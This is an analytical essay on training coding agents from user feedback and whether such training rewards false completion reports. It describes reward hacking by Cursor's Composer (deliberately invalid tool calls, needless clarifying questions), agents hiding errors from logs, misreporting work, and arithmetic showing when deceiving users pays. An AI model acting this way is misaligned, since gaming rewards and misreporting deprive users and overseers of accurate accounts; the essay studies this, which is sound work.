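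Return visits also provided no independent check on the thumbs ratings that had helped to train HH, since both favoured it. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) cites a person who worked on GPT-4o as recalling that training on user signals, including one-click feedback, produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. In a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to make better use of those signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that another memo, two months earlier, had set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

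OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because it had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. People inside the company had credited the model with large increases in daily users. A model can therefore retain users even when its developer concludes that it is harming some of them.

Many of these users came back for companionship or reassurance. Programmers need software that runs, so false reports should lower retention more for coding agents than for chat companions.

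Very little is public about whether the makers of coding agents choose versions by retention. Heule and Katz do not list return visits among the metrics for Cursor's tests, although any company that sells subscriptions has reason to watch them. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt's work includes studying what makes developers quietly switch away from a model in the middle of a task. A switch happens sooner than a cancelled subscription and points to a particular model, but a developer who still believes the model's false report has no reason to switch.

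## How feedback from deployed tools is turned into training

Cursor uses people's reactions both to choose between finished versions of its agent and to update the underlying model several times a day. It first used the second method, which Jackson and colleagues call real-time reinforcement learning, on Tab. In March 2026 they described how the company had extended it to its agent model, Composer.

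Coding models usually learn in simulations. A company gives the model a copy of a codebase and a task, lets it run commands, and scores the result. Jackson and colleagues find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. Researchers can have a second model play the user, but its patience and priorities will differ from those of real people, and the model in training will adapt to the simulated user. Training on real sessions avoids that error.

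### From a user's reaction to a new model in five hours

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Cursor serves Composer's checkpoints through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user, and each training cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor puts the current checkpoint into service.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, until Cursor has billions of tokens of interaction.
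3. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. It runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including CursorBench, a private benchmark of engineering tasks, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, but they do not publish the formula. The tests in the fifth step can stop a checkpoint that has become worse at coding. They can catch one that has become less accurate in reporting its work only if a test compares those reports with what the agent did.

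### Why the data should come from the current model

Training data is on-policy when it comes from the same model that the training will update. Jackson and colleagues want Composer's data to be fully or almost fully on-policy, so the speed of the cycle matters to them.

Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping. Suppose users find the current checkpoint's explanations too long, and training on their reactions makes the explanations shorter. If Cursor kept training on the same reactions for a week, the explanations would keep shrinking, because the old data would contain no reactions to explanations that were too short. With a fresh batch every few hours, users of the shorter version can object.

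Even fresh data is noisy, and training needs large batches to make any progress. This is partly because each live request produces only one attempt. In a simulation, the model can try the same task eight times. If two attempts succeed, training can favour those two over the other six, and the difficulty of the task doesn't affect the comparison. Cursor's research team compared several attempts at each simulated task when training a later model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). When a live user rejects an edit, there is no other attempt to show whether the agent did badly or the task was close to impossible.

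An open-source project ran into the same limit when it tried to reproduce Tab's training. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that methods that compare a group of answers do not suit a service that gives one answer and receives one verdict per request. The team chose a different algorithm and, lacking enough real users, had a language model score the completions. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model about 20 times its size. But the same language model supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the result does not show how programmers would have reacted.

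The preference for fresh data also favours early reactions. At one update every five hours, Cursor may have updated a checkpoint more than 30 times by the time a user complains, a week later, about a broken endpoint. Cursor could still use the complaint, but only as old data. Reactions that arrive within an hour fit the cycle far better, but users form them before they have had much time to test the work.

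### What changed for users

Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B testing of the method on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are small. If the figures are relative changes and 10% of follow-ups showed dissatisfaction before, 9.7% would afterwards. At Cursor's scale, an effect of this size could easily be statistically reliable, but readers cannot check because the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

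The drop in latency makes the other two figures harder to interpret. People who wait less may complain less about the same code. The agent may also have become faster by doing less, for example by running fewer checks before reporting back. If users did not notice the missing checks, the other two figures would not get worse. Jackson and colleagues do not explain what reduced the latency. An A/B test that slowed the new version down to the old one's speed would separate the effect of faster answers from that of better ones.

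The test also measures something close to what the training rewarded. Composer's reward depends partly on its edits and on users' responses, and the test counts lasting edits and unhappy responses. The test therefore shows that the training achieved its immediate aim, but it is weaker evidence that the code was better. OpenAI's A/B test failed to expose the fault in a model trained partly on thumbs ratings for the same reason.

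### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer's live training. Both show how an agent can learn to avoid a low reward without doing better work, although neither involved the agent falsely reporting that it had finished a task.

The first concerned tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

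Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. On a task that the model completes 30% of the time, a real attempt gets an average reward of −0.4, while a broken call in effect gets 0, because Cursor had discarded those examples. Broken calls were never rewarded, but they still became more common, probably because each time training made a failed attempt less probable, it made everything else the model might do slightly more probable, and it never penalized broken calls.

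Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If an agent's behaviour can determine whether an example is discarded, the rule for discarding it becomes part of the reward, even if it looks like ordinary data cleaning, as Cursor's original rule probably did. Similarly, if a company trained only on sessions with a follow-up message, it would never penalise a false report that left the user satisfied enough to close the window without replying.

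In the second case, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it would not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to hold back never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

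Tab's simplified reward favours making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and holding back when it is lower. Something in Composer's reward removed the incentive to act when the odds were good enough, but Jackson and colleagues do not explain what.

A clarifying question can be what the user needs. In the migration of ten endpoints, the agent might ask whether the new service should keep the old login check, and the answer would change the code. But if the agent asks only because any attempt would probably fail, the user does not learn this, and a candid agent would have told them. The wording could be the same in both cases, so a company cannot measure candour by counting how often an agent asks for help or expresses doubt.

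A reward that discourages needless questions could also discourage necessary ones, or make the agent continue when it should stop and report a problem. Jackson and colleagues do not describe how the revised reward distinguishes these situations.

In this case, live feedback favoured attempting less, so it does not always favour claims of success. The effect depends on which failures the company can attribute to the agent. An agent that loses reward for bad edits but not for missing ones can get more reward by attempting fewer edits, whereas one that loses reward only when users notice missing work can get more by hiding what it left undone.

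### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that the model is less likely to go uncaught. In a simulation, cheating just earns a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each hack effectively alerts Cursor to a problem.

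Cursor's experience with simulations supports part of this argument. Some of its training tasks require the model to rebuild a feature that has been deleted from a codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one task in which the model found a leftover Python type-checker cache and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature, and another in which it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. These tricks work only if the answer already exists somewhere in the environment. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted original for the agent to find, and the customer will notice if the feature does not work when they use it.

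Unforgiving users help only if the reward reflects their reactions. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition", but both of the hacks they report arose because it did not. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so any dislike could not affect the training.

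The user also has to notice the problem. Both hacks changed things engineers could track, namely invalid calls and the rate of editing. If the model gradually made more false reports and users believed them, users would keep the edits and complaints would stay low. Cursor's published measures would then improve or show no change.

### Training on engineers' labelled replies

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, uses a fixed set of past conversations instead of a live service. The team's judge model labelled the senior engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative, and the paper compares three ways of training on the labelled replies.

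Plain supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every response in the data, whatever the user thought of it. If *π*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the next token *y*ₜ, given everything before it, training minimises

loss = −average of log *π*(*y*ₜ).

The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens in the data. Reweighted fine-tuning multiplies each token's term by a weight *w*:

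loss = −average of *w* × log *π*(*y*ₜ).

The team set *w* to 1.2 for responses users approved, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for those they rejected. The model still learns to imitate rejected responses, but a little less strongly.

Giving rejected responses slightly less weight raised the score, but reducing their weight further lowered it. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software projects, the score was 41.8% with equal weights, 44.4% with a weight of 0.8, and 35.1% with a weight of 0.5. It was 37.2% when the team ignored rejected responses. The team concludes that these responses still contain useful material. For example, an agent may search the code sensibly and edit the right file before making the one mistake that annoys the user. The gap of more than nine points between weights of 0.5 and 0.8 also shows that the method is very sensitive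 to the choice of weight.

Span-KTO can train the model to avoid a rejected response, rather than just to imitate it less. It adapts KTO, an earlier method that learns from separate good and bad examples, so it does not need two answers to the same request. A span is normally everything the agent produces in response to one user request, and all its tokens share one label.

For each positive or negative span *S*, the method measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

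*r*(*S*) = sum over the span of [log *π*(*y*ₜ) − log *π*₀(*y*ₜ)],

where *π*₀ is a frozen copy of the original model. The paper calls *r* an implicit reward, although it measures a change in the model and not a user's reaction. The method then subtracts a running average *z* of recent spans' values, giving *a* = *r* − *z*. The loss depends on the label:

- for an approved span, loss = −*λ*₊ × *σ*(*βa*)
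- for a rejected span, loss = −*λ*₋ × *σ*(−*βa*)

The function *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant *β* sets how strongly the model responds to the labels, and the two *λ* values set the weight given to each kind of span. Training lowers the loss by making approved spans more likely than the running average and rejected spans less likely.

With the team's best setting of *β* = 0.01 and *λ*₋ = 1, a rejected span at the average has a loss of −0.50. If the model makes the span less likely, so that *a* falls to −50, the loss improves to −0.62. If *a* rises to 50, the loss worsens to −0.38. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so one span cannot dominate training.

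Span-KTO applies the ordinary imitation loss to neutral spans. If a user doesn't notice that a report is false and the judge labels the next request neutral, Span-KTO trains the model to imitate that report, as plain fine-tuning would. If the user discovers the fault and complains, the method makes the whole response less likely, including any parts that were sound.

Span-KTO scored highest on all five of the team's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning and about 55% for reweighting. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software around it, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, only slightly ahead of reweighting at 67.0%.

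The baseline models imitated the same conversations, so the comparison shows that the labels add information, but not that users' reactions are better training material than automatic tests. The team also reports each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate every method's results somewhat.

### Communication on unsolved tasks

The Qwen Team then used a judge model to score the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six categories, with higher scores for fewer problems. On solved tasks, Span-KTO improved the scores over plain fine-tuning by 0.5% to 6.8%. On unsolved tasks, it raised the scores for efficiency by 34.5%, communication by 26.5% and execution by 13.9%.

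In published work on training with programmers' feedback, the communication score comes closest to measuring how candidly agents report unfinished work. The team concludes that its model explains problems more clearly when it cannot finish a task, and argues that users' trust depends largely on how an agent behaves when it fails. If training on users' reactions inevitably led agents to disguise failure, these scores would probably fall.

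However, communication covers seven items, and only one concerns whether the agent states what is done, what is not done and what risks remain. The others include conciseness, format, whether the user can copy and run the commands, and whether the agent remembers earlier preferences. If the judge weights the items equally and the average starts at 2.0, a 26.5% rise takes it to 2.53. The other six items could produce that rise by gaining about 0.6 points each, even if the item on status did not change.

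The rubric also tests whether an agent's claims about verification are true, but that item falls under execution. An agent scores 0 on it if its claims contradict the visible evidence, for instance if it reports success when the test log shows a failure. An agent that made only partial progress but clearly described the remaining risks should lose few points. The team does not publish separate scores for the two items, so neither the 26.5% nor the 13.9% measures report accuracy.

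The two models also failed on different tasks. Plain fine-tuning left 45.8% of SWE-bench Verified unsolved, and Span-KTO left 40.2%. The tasks that the Span-KTO model failed were probably harder on average, which should have lowered its scores if anything, so this difference is unlikely to explain the improvement. A more serious limitation is that a model scored the reports and no user read them.

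The result may also depend on who supplied the feedback. Senior engineers working on their own company's software are likely to notice a broken endpoint and object when the model reports it as finished. Less experienced users would more often have missed the fault and replied with a neutral request for the next feature, and the model would have learned to imitate more of the false reports.

### Learning directly from the next message

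The Qwen Team's method needs a judge to turn each reply into a label. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) remove that step. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely the model would have been to write its previous response if it had seen that message first.

Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y*ᵢ a token of the response and *o* the user's next message. The training signal for that token is

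*A*ᵢ = log [*π*(*y*ᵢ given *x* and *o*) / *π*(*y*ᵢ given *x*)],

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the response. If the message makes a token less likely, *A*ᵢ is negative and training discourages the token. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that they had wanted only the one word. Knowing that objection, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If a word's probability fell from 60% to 20%, its signal would be log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1.

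The method can therefore penalise particular words, whereas Span-KTO gives a whole response one label. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions. When the model was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, the second score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The conversations were ordinary chats with older versions of ChatGPT, so the results do not show how the method would affect a coding agent's reports.

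Report A falsely claims that all ten endpoints work. If the user replies by pasting in an error, the claim should look less likely in hindsight, and training would discourage it. If the user only asks for rate limiting, the signal should be close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated follow-ups usually gave a signal near zero, but sometimes gave a weakly positive one on words the model had been unsure about. A model that was unsure whether to write "all ten" might therefore become slightly more likely to write it. If the user leaves without replying, the method has nothing to train on.

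Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases whatever the user in the conversation was implicitly rewarding, including responses the user mistakenly approved. They warn that users' follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading responses, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish good lessons from bad ones.

A model can learn a user's preferences quickly from feedback. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. A user who was impatient with warnings about unfinished work might teach a model to leave those warnings out just as fast, though nobody has tested this.

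### Complaints as a source of training tasks

Feedback can also influence training without becoming a reward. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, described how in a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). Users click thumbs up or down and leave comments, which Cursor sorts to find where its Composer model does badly. Staff who use the model all day add their own reports, and A/B tests show which checkpoint users prefer. Cursor uses what it learns to write new evaluations and harder training tasks.

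Robinson calls this the outer loop. In the inner loop, the model practises on the tasks and is rewarded for its results. For some tasks, Cursor starts with a working application, removes a feature, and asks the model to build it again. The model earns the reward when all the tests pass. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. According to its announcement, Cursor chose and created harder tasks as the model began to solve most of the existing ones. Users' complaints are therefore only one influence on what the model practises.

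This arrangement removes much of the direct incentive to please users. A thumbs-down might lead Cursor to create tasks about migrating login checks, but the tests determine the reward. If the reward requires every test to pass and two fail, reports A and B both score zero, although one claims that all ten endpoints work and the other admits the failure, so training does not favour the accurate report.

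The choice of tasks also overlooks problems that do not appear in the feedback. A false report that nobody notices produces no complaint, so it does not prompt anyone to write a task about it. Feedback from Cursor's own engineers may fill part of the gap, since Robinson describes them as very critical users.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training with extra rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty when the agent creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. An agent can avoid that penalty by doing the work, by never listing it, or by ticking it off without doing it. Only the first helps the user, and whether the penalty favours it depends on how carefully Cursor checks the ticked items.

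Robinson also mentions evaluations of when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision. Composer's earlier reward had distorted this judgement. Such a test can include both requests that need a question and requests that do not, so an agent cannot do well by always asking.

### When an agent works for hours

Cursor expects feedback to be rarer on longer tasks, which makes a five-hour training cycle harder to sustain. If an agent works for six hours, Cursor may have replaced its checkpoint before the user sees the result, so the user is reacting to an old checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues were still adapting their system to such tasks when they wrote.

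A single verdict also gives little information about a long session. Composer's training sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at specific points in a session. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and records how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the reminder. The calculation resembles the one by Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the company supplies the hint instead of the user.

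Cursor applied this method to the model's communication as well as its coding style, and one example it gives of something worth correcting is a confusing explanation. The same method could correct an inaccurate sentence in a completion report, if someone or something had first identified it as inaccurate. Cursor does not disclose whether it used the method this way.

Research also suggests that one verdict per task may be too little feedback. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (November 2026) tested ways of steering a coding agent by adjusting its internal activity as it worked. Choosing the adjustments from whole-task outcomes appeared to make performance worse in some cases, because the agent could be stuck with a poor choice for an entire task. Combining those outcomes with hints from the model's internal activity at each turn improved results on both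 benchmarks tested. The method did not retrain the model, and the verdicts came from automatic checks, which are usually more consistent than users. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a clear reaction at the end of a long job will be enough to teach an agent which of its many steps went wrong.

Newer models have moved further towards such jobs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division was releasing Grok 4.5, a model for coding and other agent work that it had trained with Cursor. The training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*. Users' reactions may not have served as rewards, because a model can learn to predict the text of past sessions without any score for how they went. Cursor says the later Grok 4.7 was trained for longer, on harder tasks that last several hours, and checks its results more carefully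 than Grok 4.6. Careful checking would let an agent find the two broken endpoints before it wrote its report, but it would still have to tell the user about them.

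## When an optimistic report earns more than a candid one

An agent that knows two of its ten endpoints are broken can end its turn by reporting that all ten work or by naming the two that fail. Reinforcement learning makes whichever report earns the higher average reward more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone or work out the odds that the user will notice.

### The break-even detection probability

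Four quantities determine which report earns more:

- *r* is the reward when the user accepts a report of complete success.
- *c* is the penalty when the user catches a false report.
- *m* is the reward for a candid partial report.
- *d* is the detection probability.

Over many false reports, users miss the fault in a share 1 − *d* of cases, which earn *r*, and catch it in a share *d*, which cost *c*. The candid report contains nothing false to discover, so it earns *m* however carefully the user checks. The false report therefore pays more when

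(1 − *d*)*r* − *dc* > *m*.

The left side equals *r* − *d*(*r* + *c*), so the condition becomes

*d* < (*r* − *m*)/(*r* + *c*).

The numerator is how much more an undetected false report earns than a candid one. The denominator is how much the agent loses when a false report is detected, which is the forfeited *r* plus the penalty *c*.

With *r* = *c* = 1 and a candid report that scores 0, the threshold is 0.5, so overclaiming earns more on average if users catch fewer than half of the false reports. If the company counts the reply "please finish it" as a mild failure, so that *m* = −0.5, the threshold rises to 0.75. At a detection probability of 0.7, the false report then earns −0.4 on average and the candid one −0.5, so training still favours the false one.

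The table gives the threshold for other values, with *r* fixed at 1.

| Penalty for a caught false report | Candid report scores −0.5 | Candid report scores 0 | Candid report scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always pays | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first row applies if the company never connects a later complaint with the original report. In the first column of that row, a false report earns a higher reward than a candid one even if every user eventually finds the fault.

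Rewarding candour lowers the penalty needed to deter false reports. Suppose an uncaught false report scores 1 and users catch only one false report in five. If a candid report scores 0, it is the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 4. If it scores 0.5, the penalty only has to exceed 1.5. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that honesty is the better choice when the expected penalty exceeds the extra reward from deception.

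Similar arithmetic applies to a model that must either guess an answer or admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake, so that guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.1 in the table. Most benchmarks have no such penalty. SWE-bench, for instance, gives zero for both a wrong patch and an admission of failure.

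*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of *m* by training models to answer factual questions under two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. The second was the same except that it gave 0 for such admissions. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the first reward answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. With the second reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 24%. The change roughly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. However, the experiment used an automatic checker that knew the answers, whereas a user has to discover that a completion report is false.

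### What the inequality leaves out

The agent might instead be able to repair the two endpoints. A true report of complete success earns *r* and contains no false claim to detect, so repairing them is the best option if it is easy. But repairs take time and may fail.

Let *s* be the chance that another attempt succeeds, *k* its cost in reward (through a penalty for slow answers, say), and *V* the expected reward of the better-paid report on the unfinished job. Success replaces *V* with *r*, so another attempt pays when

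*s*(*r* − *V*) > *k*.

With *r* = *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.2, the false report earns 0.6. If *k* is 0.2, another attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 50%. If the agent could send only candid reports, which score 0, that threshold would be 20%. An agent that can earn more from a false report than a candid one therefore also has less incentive to finish the work.

Some reports fall between A and B. "The migration is complete, though some login paths may need attention" might keep most of the reward for success, and the user may be less angry on finding the fault. The inequality also treats *d* as fixed, but people who catch one false report will probably check the next more carefully. Without Composer's reward formula, the thresholds can't show whether Cursor's product rewards an optimistic report more than a candid one.

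### One reward for the code and the wording

A user's reaction usually gives training one number for a whole turn. Working out which parts of the turn were responsible for that number is called credit assignment. GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every token in an attempt the same value, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, points out that one wrong tool call at the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

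Training credits the completion report along with the code. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task succeed and earn 1, while the other four fail and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. If "Everything works perfectly!" appears in three of the successes and one of the failures, its total is +1. Training therefore makes the sentence more likely, although the sentence contributed nothing to the code.

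This doesn't necessarily lead to false reports. The model writes its report after seeing its own test results, so it can learn to use the cheerful sentence only when the tests pass. But if users overlook some of the failures, the sentence earns the full reward in those cases too. The habit may also spread from finished jobs to unfinished ones.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly a small model picks up rewarded wording. The researchers deliberately biased a judge model, for example by having it give a bonus to answers that contained self-praise or certain words, and measured how often the rewarded feature appeared in good answers early in training. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus after about 116 training steps when the feature was slightly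 more common in good answers. It took about 478 steps when the feature was clearly less common in good answers, as self-praise was. The order was the same on a set of medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the wording along with the successful answers it appears in. Because the judge also rewarded the wording directly, the experiment does not show that appearing in successful answers would be enough on its own to reinforce it.

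OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar fault in the company's production models. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but such mentions rose almost as fast, in relative terms, without those instructions. Staff later noticed them in Codex too. The mentions were mostly harmless, but they show that a reward can reinforce a turn of phrase nobody meant to encourage, and that the phrase can then appear where the reward never applied.

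### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models what happens when people judge work they can't fully see. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts and training favours the kind they prefer. In the paper's model, the agent sees everything that happens, but the evaluator sees only certain observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from these observations and tends to prefer the attempt that seems more valuable.

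Let *G* be the true value of an attempt and *G*ₒ the value the evaluator would expect after seeing the observations. There are two possible errors:

overestimation = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)

underestimation = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ).

RLHF trains the agent to maximise the average of *G*ₒ, which is how good the work looks. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, each by comparison with an agent that behaves in the truly best way:

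- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained agent causes more overestimation on average and its work looks better.
- **Overjustification** means that the trained agent causes less underestimation on average but its work is worth less. It has spent too much effort on making a good impression.

Their main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. If no behaviour both looks best and is truly the best, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

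Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. Suppose the best agent's work is worth 8 but looks worth 7, while the trained agent's work is worth 6 but looks worth 9. The best agent's work looks one point worse than it is, and the trained agent's looks three points better. That four-point difference can come only from more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

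In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It can skip CUDA, install it normally so that any errors appear in the log, or install it with a command that discards error messages. When the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure.

Suppose skipping the step is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because hidden errors are harder to repair. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and otherwise that the step was skipped, will value the log at −3. That is better than a visible failure, so training favours hiding errors. If the evaluator puts that chance at 90%, the silent log is valued at −5.4 and training favours showing the errors. The incentive reverses when the chance of a hidden failure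 is five-sixths, or about 83%.

Suspicious evaluators can also make an agent behave worse. In one of the simulations by Lang and colleagues, an evaluator with 90% suspicion led the agent to attempt the CUDA installation when it should have skipped it, because skipping would have looked like a hidden failure. In a second example, an evaluator who distrusts silence leads the agent to fill the log with details that the evaluator would rather not read. A coding agent trained by suspicious users might pad its reports with test output or run unnecessary checks.

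Lang and colleagues exclude agents that tell people the outcome themselves, as an agent does in a completion report. The theorem can still apply if the message counts as part of what happened, but the result then depends on how much the evaluator believes it. If the user believes Report A and never opens the log, the agent doesn't need to hide an error message.

A reward model can make matters worse if its input includes more than the user saw. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up without seeing that two tests failed. A reward model trained on the full record may learn that such failures are acceptable. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies this mismatch in ordinary RLHF and suggests that training the reward model only on what the person saw would avoid it in some cases.

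### Why false reports may not pay

The case against a general incentive to overclaim is strong for software, because running the code can expose a false claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

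Running the code is also common. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the researchers' answers described running AI-written code to see whether it produced errors, and 22.5% described examining its output. Baumann and colleagues describe many real users as "very nitpicky", and these users' sessions typically run over several turns, which gives them repeated chances to object.

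When users do catch a false claim, their reaction can count heavily against the agent. Yang and colleagues traced cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. On average, dealing with the problem took 4.3 further user turns and almost 13 minutes of agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of those complaints may lower the scores of the agent's later responses rather than that of the original report, so the burden on the user is not the same as *c*.

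Having more complaints than praise also favours candour, as long as neither users nor the model that labels their replies treats an honest admission as a fault. In the Qwen Team's data, negative rounds outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one, and most rounds were neutral. If an unnoticed false report earns a neutral 0, a caught one earns −1 and a candid report earns 0, the threshold is zero and overclaiming never earns more than candour. But if half of the candid reports draw a complaint that also scores −1, then *m* is −0.5 and overclaiming earns more whenever users catch fewer than half of the false reports.

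These points support Cursor's argument that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, at least for faults that show up quickly. Whether they hold for a given report depends on the task, the user and the timing of the signal.

### Conditions that reverse the incentive

Task length matters because people can check only so much. A user who tries three of the ten endpoints at random has a 53% chance of hitting at least one of the two broken ones, which is just enough to make the false report score worse on average than a candid report that scores 0. If the candid report scores −0.5, the user has to try five. In a migration of 100 endpoints with two broken, three random checks would find a fault only 6% of the time. If 20 of the 100 were broken, the chance would be 49%, about the same as in the ten-endpoint job. Overclaiming therefore gains the most reward on long jobs that are almost finished,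 and false claims of completion become harder to catch as agents leave fewer faults.

Some claims are also much easier to check than others. Users see a crash as soon as they run the program, but they won't notice a broken endpoint that nobody calls. Only 2.8% of the answers in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* clearly mentioned a test suite. Even passing tests may prove little if the agent wrote them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests from the same AI that wrote the code are not independent evidence.

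Claims about actions, such as "I ran the full test suite", are harder still to check, because the code doesn't show whether they are true. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, even among the developers who checked most or all of an agent's code carefully, 61% frequently let one or more kinds of action through with little scrutiny.

Experts should be more likely to spot a false claim, and *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* cites a survey in which less experienced developers struggled most to review agents' output. Experts may also know an agent's habits. In the model by Lang and colleagues, the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. But experts also hand over more work with each prompt, so they have more text to check. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that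 an expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to about five actions and 600 words.

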